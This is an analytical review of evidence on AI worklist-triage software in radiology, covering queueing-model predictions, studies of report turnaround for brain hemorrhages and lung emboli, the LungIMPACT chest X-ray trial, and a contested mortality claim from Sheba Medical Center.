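Thompson and colleagues used 10-minute reads, 10% prevalence, a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 89%, the averages they calculated from 82 cleared devices. With one radiologist busy 80% of the time and interruption allowed, the model predicts that diseased patients save 36 of the 40 minutes they would wait under FIFO. Elsewhere the paper gives the saving as "about an hour", which can't be right because it exceeds the whole wait. With the same inputs but no interruption, the predicted saving is about 29 minutes.

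Adding radiologists reduces the time that prioritization saves, even if each radiologist stays just as busy, because waits are already shorter when a new scan can go to whoever finishes first. With two radiologists, each busy 80% of the time, the FIFO wait in the worked example is 8.9 minutes instead of 20. Johansson and colleagues proved that the proportional gain doesn't depend on the number of radiologists if they stay equally busy. Diseased patients would still save about two-thirds of their wait, but that is 5.9 minutes instead of 13.2. This is why the FDA group concludes that triage software works best in a busy, short-staffed department.

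### QuCAD, and several tools on one list

The group released the model as free software called QuCAD, with a short tool description, *QuCAD* (2023). A user enters the prevalence, the triage software's accuracy, the read times, the number of radiologists and how busy they are. QuCAD generates artificial patients and sends each one through two simulated departments, one with the triage software and one without. Each patient has the same arrival time and read time in both, so any difference in waiting comes from the reordering.

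QuCAD handles one tool looking for one disease. A newer version, multi-QuCAD, handles several tools and diseases. Manufacturers can use it to estimate how their device would affect waits, and hospitals can use it to model their own staffing and volumes. It has been listed in the FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* since May 2026, but the FDA says there that it has not evaluated whether the catalog's tools are suitable for any specific use.

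A hospital that uses several AI tools has to decide how to order the scans they flag. It can put all flagged scans in one group and read them in order of arrival, or it can rank them by disease, so that a suspected blocked vessel goes ahead of a suspected bleed. Mastrianni and colleagues found that ranking saves more time than a single group does for the top-ranked disease, and slightly less for the next one.

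Their more important result is that prioritization can delay patients whose disease no tool is built to detect. They simulated a list of brain scans with 30-minute reads and two AI tools, one for blocked large vessels and one for subdural hemorrhage, which is bleeding between the brain and its outer covering. Some patients had a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a different and very dangerous kind of bleed. Patients with the two targeted conditions waited less, while subarachnoid patients waited longer under either ranking. With the paper's inputs and a radiologist busy 80% of the time, the formulas above give them an extra wait of about 20 minutes, on top of a FIFO wait of two hours.

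The example is somewhat artificial, because hemorrhage tools on the market generally look for any kind of bleeding. But every list contains some urgent condition that its software doesn't cover, and an evaluation that measures only the target disease will miss the delays for patients with that condition.

As the researchers made the subdural tool in the simulation less specific, it wrongly flagged more of the subarachnoid patients, until those patients waited less time than they would have without the tool, rather than more. False alarms can therefore help patients whose scans are urgent for another reason.

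False alarms are mostly harmful, though. With only the blocked-vessel tool running, patients with blocked vessels saved the most time at a false-positive rate of about 20%, and subdural patients were delayed by less than 15 minutes. As the researchers raised the rate further, the blocked-vessel patients saved less time and the subdural patients' delay grew to about 50 minutes.

### The test on 11,252 lung scans

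In October 2025, Thompson and colleagues compared QuCAD's predictions with records from an academic hospital. They worked with two researchers at the University of Chicago. Aidoc, whose lung embolism tool the hospital used, took no part in the study. The data covered 4,694 CT scans of the lung arteries from the 23 months before the tool arrived and 6,558 from the 29 months after. The researchers measured report turnaround time for the scans that showed an embolism, from the end of the scan to the first radiologist's sign-off. They separated working hours (weekdays from 8 am to 5 pm) from nights, weekends and holidays.

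The researchers estimated the workload from 527,234 archive records covering everything the same radiologists had read. A new scan arrived every 2.17 minutes on average in working hours and every 3.19 minutes outside them. The archive recorded when a radiologist closed a scan but not when they opened it, so the researchers estimated read time as the gap between consecutive closures. They did this only for residents (trainee radiologists), who tend to read without breaks. Read times averaged 12.1 minutes for scans with an embolism and 6.15 minutes for all others. If three radiologists were working, these figures imply that each was busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% outside them.

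| | Mean turnaround before | Mean turnaround after | Measured saving (95% confidence interval) | Predicted saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) | 29.6 min |
| Other hours | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) | 2.1 min |

The model correctly predicted that prioritization would save substantial time during working hours and almost none at other times. This is good evidence for the model's main claim, and the difference may explain why studies of the same kind of tool at different hospitals have disagreed.

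The close match in minutes is less impressive, partly because the confidence intervals are wide enough to fit many other predictions. The match also depends on three radiologists being on duty. Nobody recorded the actual number, and the department said it was three or four. With four, the predicted saving in working hours is close to zero. With two, which seems plausible at night, and scans arriving slightly more slowly than the measured average, the predicted saving outside working hours is nearly an hour. QuCAD also calculates long-run averages at a constant workload, but a queue at 95% capacity takes longer than a nine-hour working day to build up to its average.

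The researchers excluded 5,327 of the original 16,579 scans, almost a third, because the report appeared to have been finished before the scan. Staff entered scan end times by hand, sometimes late, so the exclusions probably removed many of the fastest reports. The dates imply that the tool was introduced around December 2019, so most of the "after" period fell during the COVID-19 pandemic, when patient numbers and staffing may have changed.

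The other patients on this list waited only slightly longer. Lung artery scans were only about 2% of what the radiologists read, so the tool flagged roughly one scan in 200. At that rate, the model implies an average added delay of around ten seconds for each unflagged patient during working hours. Delays were much longer in the worked example because its software checked every scan and flagged 22% of them. As hospitals add tools that look for a dozen or more findings, the share of scans flagged will move closer to that figure, and unflagged patients will wait longer.

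The model does worse at predicting the baseline wait. With the study's inputs, the standard formula for three radiologists gives an average FIFO wait of about 2.4 minutes outside working hours. Adding a 12-minute read brings the predicted turnaround to less than 15 minutes, but the hospital's actual average was 44.8, about 30 minutes longer. The gap during working hours was around 20 minutes, so something outside the model was delaying reports in both periods. At night and on weekends, the tool saved only three minutes, far less than it should have if scans were queueing for that extra half hour and radiologists were reading flagged ones first. Either most of the delay was not time in the queue, or radiologists weren't following the flags.

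## Whether hemorrhages and emboli are reported sooner

AI triage software probably speeds up reports on scans that would otherwise wait for hours or days. For emergency scans, which radiologists often open within minutes anyway, most hospital studies find a small gain or none. The evidence is weaker than the number of studies suggests, because almost all of them compare flagged scans with unflagged ones, or the months before the software was introduced with the months after. Either comparison can show a gain that the software did not cause, and a before-and-after comparison can also miss a real one.

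### Flagged scans against unflagged scans

Reviews still repeat a figure from the 2017 Geisinger test. The median time to interpretation was 19 minutes for the 94 scans that the software changed from routine to stat, and 512 minutes for the scans that stayed routine. Arbabshirani and colleagues called this a reduction from 512 to 19 minutes and wrote that new outpatient hemorrhages were diagnosed 96% faster.

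The 19-minute and 512-minute waits come from different groups of scans, though. The 512 minutes is the wait for scans the software left alone during the same weeks, and the study doesn't report how long the 94 moved scans would have waited without their new label. The two groups probably differed in other ways too. The scans came from both inpatients and outpatients, and routine outpatient scans can wait much longer than others. Only five of the 60 hemorrhages among the moved scans were new bleeds in outpatients. Many of the other 55 patients were presumably in the hospital already, some with bleeds their doctors knew about, and a radiologist might have reached their scans in well under 512 minutes without the software.

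The 96% figure is even less reliable, because the researchers reported it for the five new outpatient bleeds but calculated it from the medians for all 94 moved scans and all 253 unmoved ones. The paper gives individual times for only two of the five, the woman on warfarin and a man whose scan a radiologist read in 8 minutes.

The Geisinger test does show that radiologists treat a relabeled scan like any other stat scan, which probably saved hours for an outpatient with an unsuspected bleed. Later reviews have kept the stronger claim. The 2024 systematic review *Artificial intelligence for abnormality detection in high volume neuroimaging* describes a cut in reporting time for flagged scans from 512 to 19 minutes, and the 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* describes the same result as a reduction in time to detection.

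In *Implementation of Machine Learning Software on the Radiology Worklist*, Ginat (2021) made the same kind of comparison with 8,723 head CTs at the University of Chicago and separated the patients by location. Aidoc's software flagged 1,829 of the scans, moved them up the worklist and flashed an alert on the radiologist's screen. Ginat measured wait time for five participating radiologists. The table leaves out 1,119 scans with no recorded location.

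| Location | Scans flagged | Median wait, unflagged | Median wait, flagged | Mean wait, unflagged | Mean wait, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 201 of 3,599 | 16 min | 14 min | 85 min | 72 min |
| Inpatient | 1,457 of 3,587 | 298 min | 298 min | 390 min | 352 min |
| Outpatient | 39 of 418 | 326 min | 35 min | 674 min | 70 min |

The difference for emergency scans was not statistically significant. Ginat attributes this to radiologists reading emergency scans quickly whatever they show, which leaves little time to save. The overnight emergency radiologists, for example, read only emergency scans and the occasional stat inpatient scan.

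Flagged and unflagged inpatient scans had the same median wait, so the significant difference in their means, which the paper's abstract presents as a 10% reduction, must come from the longest waits. The software flagged 41% of inpatient scans, compared with 6% of emergency scans. Many of the flagged inpatients were probably having repeat scans of a known bleed, which would give a radiologist little reason to hurry.

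For outpatients, the medians differed by nearly five hours. This is better evidence than Geisinger's figure because Ginat compared outpatients only with other outpatients, although the comparison included just 39 flagged scans.

### The months before against the months after

Researchers can compare reporting times for scans with hemorrhage before and after the software is installed, which avoids comparing flagged scans with unflagged ones. But hospitals change in other ways over the same months, and those changes can also affect reporting times.

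In *Machine Learning and Improved Quality Metrics in Acute Intracranial Hemorrhage* (2020), Davis, Rao and colleagues compared a health system's report turnaround in the second half of 2017 with that in the first half of 2018, when the system began using software that marked head CTs likely to show bleeding. Each period had about 25,000 emergency and inpatient cases. Average turnaround fell from 75 to 69 minutes across the system, and from 67 to 59 minutes at its main trauma center.

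These averages are a poor test of prioritization because they cover all the head CTs, with or without bleeding, and reordering a list barely changes its overall average. Marked head CTs could have been reported sooner by delaying other kinds of scan, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If the software marked one head CT in seven, marked scans at the trauma center would have had to be reported an average of 56 minutes sooner to lower the head CT average by eight minutes, and the average turnaround was only 67 minutes to begin with.

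Hospital stays also got shorter for patients whom the software had no reason to flag. Emergency patients without a hemorrhage left 46 minutes sooner in the second period, while those with one left 36 minutes sooner. Inpatient stays were more than two days shorter, with or without a hemorrhage. Reports that arrive a few minutes earlier can't plausibly explain this, so something else at these hospitals was changing too.

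At a university hospital in Basel, Switzerland, the software alerted radiologists on screen but did not reorder the worklist. Seyam, Weikert and colleagues (2022), in *Utilization of Artificial Intelligence–based Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection on Emergent Noncontrast CT Images*, found that the average time until a radiologist told the emergency department about a hemorrhage fell from 70 minutes (95% confidence interval 54 to 85) to 63 (55 to 71). The second interval lies within the first. For acute hemorrhages, the average fell from 73 minutes to 58, again with overlapping intervals.

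The Basel result is compatible with either a useful gain or no gain. The team found its scans by keyword search, and 3,017 of the 4,450 patients came from the year after the software was introduced, more than twice as many as from the year before. Either the emergency department was scanning far more people or the search worked differently in the two years. The later period also included the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic.

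The largest study to report turnaround for scans with hemorrhage found no gain. In *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage*, Savage, Tanwar and colleagues (2024) studied 9,954 head CTs at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Aidoc's software ran throughout, but the radiologists read without its help in May and June 2021 and received its findings in a floating pop-up from the end of September to early December. Average turnaround for scans with hemorrhage was 147.1 minutes without AI and 149.9 minutes with it. The study's second author, Manoj Tanwar, argued against AI triage in the 2025 debate.

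The pop-ups did not make the radiologists more accurate either. Sensitivity (98.6% without AI, 98.9% with it) and overall accuracy (99.5% and 99.2%) did not change significantly, but specificity fell significantly, from 99.8% to 99.3%. On the study's counts, that means roughly 34 false reports of bleeding among 4,870 patients without a bleed, compared with about ten at the earlier rate. This fits Jha's warning about false findings. The abstract's figures are not fully consistent, however. They show the share of positive reports that were correct rising from 99.0% to 99.7%, but a specificity of 99.3% would put that share near 97.5%.

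According to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*, 24 radiologists read the scans in the first phase and 25 in the second, so the result doesn't depend on the habits of a few people. Workload is a more serious problem, because head CTs rose from about 74 a day in the first phase (3,716 in 50 days) to about 95 a day in the second (6,238 in 66 days). If the radiologists were that much busier, waits should have grown, and a steady turnaround for hemorrhages could conceal some benefit from the software. Turnaround for the scans without hemorrhage would help settle this, but the published abstract doesn't include it.

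The opposite happened in Seoul. *Impact of a computed tomography-based artificial intelligence software on radiologists’ workflow* (2025) covers 956 head CTs that two general radiologists read in the 35 days before and the 35 days after their hospital introduced AI software in January 2024. The software put a score from 0 to 100 beside each scan in the worklist, and the radiologists chose their own order. Average turnaround for scans with hemorrhage fell from 1,452 minutes to 870. It fell even more for scans without hemorrhage, from 2,084 minutes to 1,184, although prioritization should have made those wait longer. The number of scans in the study also dropped by almost a quarter, from 541 to 415, so the radiologists may simply have had less to read. (The turnaround figures for the first period also don't fit together. They imply an average of about 2,000 minutes over all scans, and the paper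 gives 1,610.)

The Seoul researchers noticed that everything had sped up, so they used a better measure, the order in which radiologists read each day's scans. The median position of a scan with hemorrhage moved from about seventh to first or second, on days with a median of 12 scans. A change in workload can't easily cause that, so the scores almost certainly changed which scans the radiologists read first. The ranking doesn't measure how many minutes this saved. Average turnaround for hemorrhages was still more than 14 hours with the software, which suggests that many scans waited for a radiologist to start on the day's pile, and moving a scan to the front of the pile doesn't shorten that wait.

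A similar problem affects *Real-World Impact of an AI-Driven Teleradiology Workflow for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, a study of a network whose radiologists read scans remotely. It compares 283 patients from June 2020 with 289 from June 2021, after the network had added AI triage. The average time before a radiologist assessed the scan fell by 13.7 minutes across all patients. It fell by 31.4 minutes for those with a hemorrhage, but they were only 12% of the total and the difference was not significant. By these figures, the average also fell by about 11 minutes for patients without a hemorrhage. Reordering the worklist doesn't explain a gain for both groups. June 2020 was an unusual month for hospitals, and the network may have changed its staffing or procedures during the year.

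### Flags switched off at random

Randomizing the flags avoids most of these problems, because flagged and unflagged scans then come from the same hospital in the same weeks and differ only by chance. Wismüller and Stockmaster (2020), in *A Prospective Randomized Clinical Trial for Measuring Radiology Study Reporting Time*, did this at the University of Rochester in New York. Aidoc's software checked 620 consecutive head CTs from emergency patients and inpatients over 14 days and identified suspected hemorrhages in 122. The researchers' system randomly showed the flag in the worklist for 66 of those scans and hid it for the other 56. A radiologist who saw an unmarked scan couldn't tell whether the software had cleared it, had never analyzed it, or had identified a suspected hemorrhage but the flag was hidden.

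Average turnaround was 73 minutes with the flag and 132 minutes without it. None of the before-and-after studies of emergency hemorrhage found a saving this large, and their designs were much weaker. But the trial was small and the times varied widely, with standard deviations of 143 and 193 minutes. Wismüller and Stockmaster reported a significant result from a one-sided test, which can detect only an improvement. The usual two-sided test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.06 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 3 minutes lost to 121 minutes saved. A few scans that sat unread for many hours could account for much of the difference.

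The design may also exaggerate the gain, because scans with hidden flags waited in the same list as flagged scans, and radiologists could read the flagged ones first. This effect was probably slight, since there were only about five flags a day.

*Re-defining Radiology Quality Assurance (QA)* (2022) describes another run of the Rochester researchers' random-flag system, covering 47 days and 1,936 head CTs. The run tested how accurately radiologists reported hemorrhages, not how quickly. A longer trial of speed would be fairly cheap for any hospital whose worklist software can hide a flag, and would answer the question better than another before-and-after study.

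### Lung emboli

Studies of lung embolism have had mixed results. Kiran Batra's team in Dallas reported a significant reduction in turnaround time, but a team at the University of Alabama at Birmingham did not.

In Dallas the software moved scans with suspected emboli to the top of the worklist. Batra's team compared October 2018 to March 2019 with the same months a year later, which at least removes seasonal differences. Yee reports in *AI reduces report turnaround time for PE-positive CTPA exams* that the first period had 1,335 scans of the lung arteries and the second had 1,166, of which the software reprioritized 148. For scans that showed an embolism, average turnaround fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. Nearly all of the gain was in wait time, which fell from 33.4 to 21.4 minutes. Read time was 26.5 minutes before and 26.3 after (Imaging Technology News, 2023). One would expect this if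 the software changed only when a radiologist opened the scan.

The size of the gain is uncertain. The study's abstract, which Aidoc has posted on its website, gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 26.0 minutes for the reduction in turnaround. During regular working hours, the average wait fell from 43.7 to 15.3 minutes for scans that doctors had ordered as routine, but did not fall significantly for urgent or stat scans.

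The size of the saving depends on which scans are compared, as an earlier version of the Dallas work shows. Batra, Xi and Peshock (2023), in the conference abstract *Artificial Intelligence Reduces Turnaround Time For Interpretation of CT Angiograms*, reported that the wait for routine scans fell by 46 minutes, from 59 to 13. The abstract appears to compare flagged scans from the later period with all routine scans from the earlier one, whether or not they showed an embolism. The published study compared only scans that showed an embolism, and found a saving of 28 minutes for routine scans in working hours. The dates and hours also differ, so the comparison group may not explain the whole gap.

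The Alabama embolism study, by Steven Rothenberg and colleagues, had two phases, like the later hemorrhage study at the same university. Radiologists read 503 scans without AI in one phase and 1,023 with it in the other. According to AuntMinnie's *How effective is AI for detecting PE on CTPA studies?*, the average wait for scans with an embolism fell from 21.5 to 11.3 minutes, a highly significant drop. But the average interpretation time rose from 27.7 to 31.9 minutes, which offset part of the gain, and the fall in total turnaround was not significant. The increase in interpretation time was also just short of significant (p = 0.06). It may be due to chance, or radiologists may look longer at a scan when they know the software has flagged it.

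The Alabama radiologists missed 6.1% of emboli with AI and 12.3% without it, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Among emboli that the researchers classed as clinically insignificant, they missed 14% with AI and 33% without it. That difference was statistically significant, but finding more of these emboli may not help patients much.

The table below compares these results with others. The emergency department figure comes from Schmuelling and colleagues (2021), as cited by Thompson and colleagues. Thompson's group also supplies the Alabama turnaround figures and the Chicago data, which it collected to test its queueing model. The Seattle study, from the University of Washington, used scans from September 2023 to March 2024 and measured the time until the clinical team heard the result. Ali Nabipoor presented it at an RSNA meeting, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves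 diagnosis of acute PE, and thus patient care*.

| Study | Average before | Average after | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schmuelling, emergency department | – | – | 7 min (not significant) |
| Alabama | 52.1 min | 44.0 min | 8.1 min (not significant) |
| Dallas | 59.9 min | 47.6 min | 12.2 min (0.6 to 26.0) |
| Chicago, working hours | 68.9 min | 46.7 min | 22.2 min (5.9 to 38.6) |
| Chicago, other hours | 44.8 min | 42.0 min | 2.8 min (−11.1 to 16.7) |
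| Seattle | 64.4 min | 33.5 min | 30.9 min (significant) |

The studies disagree less than their headlines suggest. All found a saving, and every figure except Seattle's lies within the Dallas confidence interval. The difference between the eight minutes saved in Alabama and the 12 saved in Dallas could easily be due to chance, even though the first counts as a negative result and the second as a positive one. For suspected emboli, a reasonable estimate is an average saving of about ten minutes, and more where scans wait longer. The true average could be smaller, because all of these studies compared one period with another.

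### Incidental emboli in a five-day backlog

By far the largest gain comes from scans that nobody had ordered to look for a clot. Topff, Ranschaert and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Tool for Detection and Worklist Prioritization Reduces Time to Diagnosis*, studied 11,736 routine chest CTs of cancer patients at a cancer center with a backlog of unread scans. About one scan in 80 showed an embolism. The study had three periods of 15 weeks each:

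- From April to July 2019, radiologists worked as usual. Scans with an embolism waited a median of 7,714 minutes, or more than five days, before a radiologist opened them.
- From November 2019 to February 2020, staff radiologists looked quickly through new scans for emboli during working hours and reported any they found at once. The median was 4,973 minutes, about three and a half days.
- From June to September 2020, Aidoc's software marked suspected emboli with a bright color in the worklist. The median was 87 minutes.

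This is also a before-and-after study, but there was still a backlog in the third period. The software missed four emboli in the scans it analyzed then, and those scans waited between 21 hours and almost nine days. The researchers also compared waiting times for scans with and without emboli within each period, which allows for changes in staffing, and the gap was clearly widest with the software. The number of scans hardly changed between periods. No plausible change in staffing would shorten the wait for scans with emboli by several days and leave the wait for other scans unchanged.

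In the middle period, the researchers tested whether people could do the AI's job by taking a quick look at the scans. They found no clear evidence that this helped, and they attribute this to the time it took. Even when radiologists read the scans in full, their reports missed 47 of the 105 emboli across the first two periods, so a quick look could hardly have caught them all. With the software, they missed one of 38.

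Those missed emboli also mean that the study understates the benefit. Topff's team measured the time until a radiologist opened the scan and called it the "detection and notification time". In the first two periods, radiologists missed nearly half of the emboli, but the study still recorded a detection time for them.

The study leaves out scans that the software failed to process, which were 7% of the total in the third period. Two of them showed an embolism, and those patients got no benefit from the flags.

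The reduction in reporting time applies to hospitals with long delays. Thompson and colleagues note that Savage and colleagues, in Alabama, found no significant change in turnaround for incidental emboli. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the study had 1,467 scans before AI and 3,182 with it. Topff told the RSNA in 2025 that prioritization matters most where reports already take a long time.

### Queues, labels and alerts

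Department workload explains much of the pattern. The software saved days in the cancer center's backlog, 22 minutes in Chicago during working hours, and almost nothing in Chicago at night. Emergency head CTs in Chicago waited a median of only about 15 minutes, so the software had little time to save.

The priority label explains most of the rest, because routine scans account for most of the waiting time. Geisinger's software analyzed only routine scans. In Chicago the clear gain for head CTs was among outpatients, in Dallas the gain during working hours was among routine orders, and 97% of the cancer center's scans came from outpatients. The software therefore has the least effect on reporting time at hospitals that use it mainly on stat scans from the emergency department, unless those scans also have to queue.

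Neither explanation fits the Alabama hemorrhage study, where reports took almost two and a half hours on average, which should have left plenty of time to save. But a long turnaround doesn't always mean a long queue. A trainee's draft may wait for a senior radiologist's signature, or a radiologist may open a scan promptly and finish the report much later. Moving a scan up the list doesn't shorten either delay. A fifth of the Alabama scans showed a hemorrhage, so many were probably follow-up scans of known bleeds, as in the Chicago wards.

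The kind of alert may also matter. The Alabama and Basel hemorrhage studies relied on pop-ups, and Seyam and colleagues cite earlier work by O'Neill and colleagues in which turnaround improved only when the software actively reordered the list. But a flag in the worklist apparently worked in Rochester, as did a bright color at the cancer center. In the Alabama embolism study, the wait fell by almost half even though the researchers had not built the AI into the worklist. Pop-ups may be the weakest way to deliver a flag, but these studies differ in too many other ways to prove it.

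### What the clock measures

The studies disagree partly because they timed different intervals. Ginat measured the time until a radiologist opened the scan, while the Rochester trial measured the time until clinicians could see a first report. In the Alabama embolism study, the wait fell significantly but the report turnaround did not, so the result depends on which measure is used. In Basel, radiologists phoned their results to the emergency department before writing the report, so report turnaround alone would not have shown when the treating doctor found out. Seyam's team also timed the communication of the finding.

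Averages can also be misleading because a few scans wait far longer than the rest. In the Chicago embolism data, average turnaround during working hours fell by 22 minutes, but the median fell by only 13, from 35.4 to 22.4 minutes. Much of the average reduction came from fewer extreme delays. Preventing those delays may be the most valuable thing the software does, but a typical patient gains less time than the average reduction.

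Some newer studies measure times that can't show whether prioritization speeds up reporting. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, from 2026, reports a difference of about 59 minutes between the AI system and radiologists and calls it a clinically important gain. The figure compares how soon the software produced a result with how soon a radiologist did. It would be the same if nobody ever looked at the software's output, so it doesn't show that any patient's report arrived sooner.

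*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, also from 2026, did measure report turnaround in live use and found that it fell. But the department introduced AI triage together with structured report templates and direct assignment of scans to radiologists, and the researchers could not separate the effects. The templates alone could have shortened turnaround, even if radiologists had kept reading scans in the order they arrived.

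## Whether faster reports change patient care

In LungIMPACT, the English randomized trial of chest X-rays, AI prioritization cut the median report turnaround time by 13 hours but had no measurable effect on how soon patients received a diagnosis or started treatment.

Woznitza and colleagues ran the trial at five National Health Service (NHS) trusts from July 2023 to December 2024, using X-rays ordered by family doctors. They randomized days, rather than patients, to have prioritization on or off. The software, qXR from the Indian company Qure.ai, analyzed every X-ray, and whoever wrote the report could see its markings on any day. On prioritization days, it also sent a notification to the worklist when it detected a possible abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray at once. Because the markings were available in both groups, only the prioritization differed.

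The researchers analyzed 93,326 X-rays and found 558 patients with lung cancer. All times in the table are medians, counted from the X-ray.

| Time to | Without prioritization | With prioritization |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47 hours | 34 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan (all scans) | 53 days | 53 days |
| CT scan (those within 14 days) | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
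| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. Cancers were also no less advanced at diagnosis. (The median time to CT is longer than the time to diagnosis because it includes many patients without cancer, who often had a CT months later for some other reason.)

Even the 13 hours may be slightly too high. X-rays from ordinary days often waited two days for a report, so they shared a worklist with flagged X-rays from prioritization days and may have waited longer because of them.

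The trial can't rule out a small gain in time to diagnosis. The confidence interval runs from 17% shorter to 16% longer, or about a week either way, so the trial could not have detected a saving of 13 hours, though half a day matters little in lung cancer. The researchers hoped that a quick report would lead to a quick CT, which NHS guidance asks for within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, preferably on the same day. According to ISRCTN's *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), the trial's public registration, staff might ask patients to wait for their result on prioritization days and then send them straight to CT. This rarely happened, and there were 88 same-day CTs with prioritization and 84 without. Within 72 hours, there were 241 with prioritization and 236 without.

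Prioritization may have brought some CT scans forward. On prioritization days, 3.4% of patients had a CT within 14 days (1,452 of 42,833), compared with 3.0% on other days (1,314 of 44,112), a larger gap than chance would usually produce. The paper compares how soon these early scans happened but doesn't test whether there were more of them. The extra scans, about four per 1,000 patients, did not lead to noticeably earlier diagnoses.

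In a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, Nick Woznitza said, "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." He listed the steps that follow: telling the patient, the CT and clinic appointments, and the meeting of specialists.

An earlier trial by the same group supports this. Radiographers, the staff who take the X-rays, reported them immediately and sent patients with suspicious results directly to a same-day CT. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. Reporting took only about two of the 46 days in LungIMPACT, so a saving of 31 days can't have come from faster reporting alone. It presumably came from skipping the letters and appointments needed once a patient has gone home. The earlier trial had only 49 patients with cancer, all at one site, so the true saving could be much smaller.

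LungIMPACT also looked more promising before it finished. Carey, in *Chest x-ray AI triage can improve lung cancer CT routing*, reported interim results from late 2024 in which the time to CT was 27 days with prioritization and 32 without, a significant difference. That difference disappeared in the full data, which is a good example of why researchers avoid interim analyses. Clarke and Ndwandwe (2025) had written in the trial's *Health Economic Analysis Plan* that there would be no interim analysis.

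Woznitza's team advises against worklist prioritization for these X-rays. It suggests that an AI flag should instead trigger an immediate human review and, if the reviewer agrees, a prearranged set of further tests. This advice doesn't cover using the software as a reading aid, because LungIMPACT had no group without AI. Clarke and Ndwandwe note that most of the NHS still reports chest X-rays without AI, and they planned a separate economic comparison with that practice.

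Hospitals in Grampian, in northern Scotland, changed the pathway when they introduced the software. They set it to flag only as many X-rays as the later steps could handle, according to SHTG's *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinician review of chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2025), an assessment for the Scottish health service. Woznitza and colleagues report that the average time to treatment there fell from 58 to 51 days, at an extra cost of £3.59 per X-ray. But the hospitals also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway, any of which could explain the reduction.

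### The 30% disagreement

In LungIMPACT, the software and the final report disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, or 30.3%. The researchers compared up to 29 findings on each X-ray and counted a disagreement about any one of them, so this figure is not an error rate for either the software or the reports. For example, a radiologist and the software could agree about a suspicious lump, but the X-ray would still count as a disagreement if only the software flagged an enlarged heart.

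The figure also doesn't measure how often the software would disagree with a radiologist working alone. Reporters could see the software's markings, and some may have changed their minds because of them, so independent readings might have differed from the software's more often.

Experienced chest radiologists and radiographers reviewed 26,505 of the disputed X-rays and found nothing to act on in 21,511. The itemized results show actionable findings in the other 4,994, or 19%. Most of these were incidental findings for the family doctor to follow up, and 1,231 called for a CT because of suspected lung cancer or a nodule. The paper's abstract lists 6,750 cases with actionable findings, or 23.9%, which is correct only if it includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.

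The paper's sensitivity and specificity figures come only from X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed about at least one finding. Those figures, such as the 40% specificity for opacities (pale patches on the lung), therefore don't describe the software's accuracy in ordinary use.

More worryingly, 53 of the 558 patients with cancer had a report recorded as normal and an AI result recorded as abnormal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both were abnormal. Some of these cancers were probably visible and could have been caught earlier. But an AI result counted as abnormal if the software marked anything, even if it wasn't the cancer, and the researchers knew of only a few definite mistakes by reporters. Cancers that are hard to see also take longer to diagnose, whatever the software does. Moving these 53 patients' X-rays up the worklist could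 only have produced a normal report sooner.

### Deaths from hemorrhage at Sheba

Sheba Medical Center in Israel has reported the most striking benefit from AI triage. *The impact on clinical outcomes after 1 year of implementation* (Kotovich, Twig and colleagues, 2023) compares 289 emergency patients with brain hemorrhage from 2017 with 298 from 2019, after Aidoc's software began alerting radiologists to suspected bleeds. Mortality fell from 27.7% to 17.5% at 30 days and from 31.8% to 21.7% at 120 days. Average disability at discharge fell from 3.17 to 2.84 on the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

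The mortality percentages are misleading because they leave out some of the survivors. Kotovich and colleagues excluded patients who died more than 30 days after admission from the 30-day calculation, even though those patients were alive on day 30. This removed 61 patients from the 2017 group but only 23 from the 2019 group, probably because the records ended in May 2020. They covered at least two years after admission for the 2017 patients, but only four months for some of the 2019 patients.

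Counting those patients as survivors gives a smaller difference:

| | 2017, before AI | 2019, with AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died within 30 days | 63 of 289 (21.8%) | 48 of 298 (16.1%) | 0.08 |
| Died within 120 days | 77 of 289 (26.6%) | 63 of 298 (21.1%) | 0.12 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Mortality may still have fallen, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the paper suggests.

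The two groups of patients also differed in how many took drugs that make bleeding harder to stop. In 2017, 42% were taking blood thinners or drugs that stop platelets from clumping, compared with 29% in 2019. Kotovich's team adjusted for such differences. But recorded use of these drugs fell just as sharply among the hospital's stroke and heart attack patients, so the hospital may have changed how it recorded them, which would make the adjustment unreliable.

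Those stroke and heart attack patients were the study's control groups, and their mortality did not fall. This is the best evidence in the software's favor, because a general improvement in the hospital's care should have helped them too. But it can't rule out an improvement in hemorrhage care unrelated to the software. The number of patients with strokes caused by blocked vessels also rose from 608 to 1,126, so the hospital was either treating a different population or classifying patients differently.

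It is also unclear how the software would have prevented deaths. CT turnaround fell only from 8.24 to 7.2, in units the paper doesn't state, and the change was not significant. Kotovich and colleagues suggest that the flags made radiologists more alert to faint bleeds. Finding more of these bleeds could save lives, but it could also lower the 2019 group's death rate without helping anyone, because the study included only patients whose reports showed a hemorrhage and the additional cases would be milder.

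Length of stay is another common measure. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* describes a study by Petry and colleagues in which the average hospital stay for hemorrhage fell from 10.9 to 9.6 days after one hospital adopted Aidoc's software. At Sheba, length of stay did not change significantly. Davis's team found shorter stays at a different health system even among patients with no hemorrhage, so other changes at a hospital can easily affect this measure.

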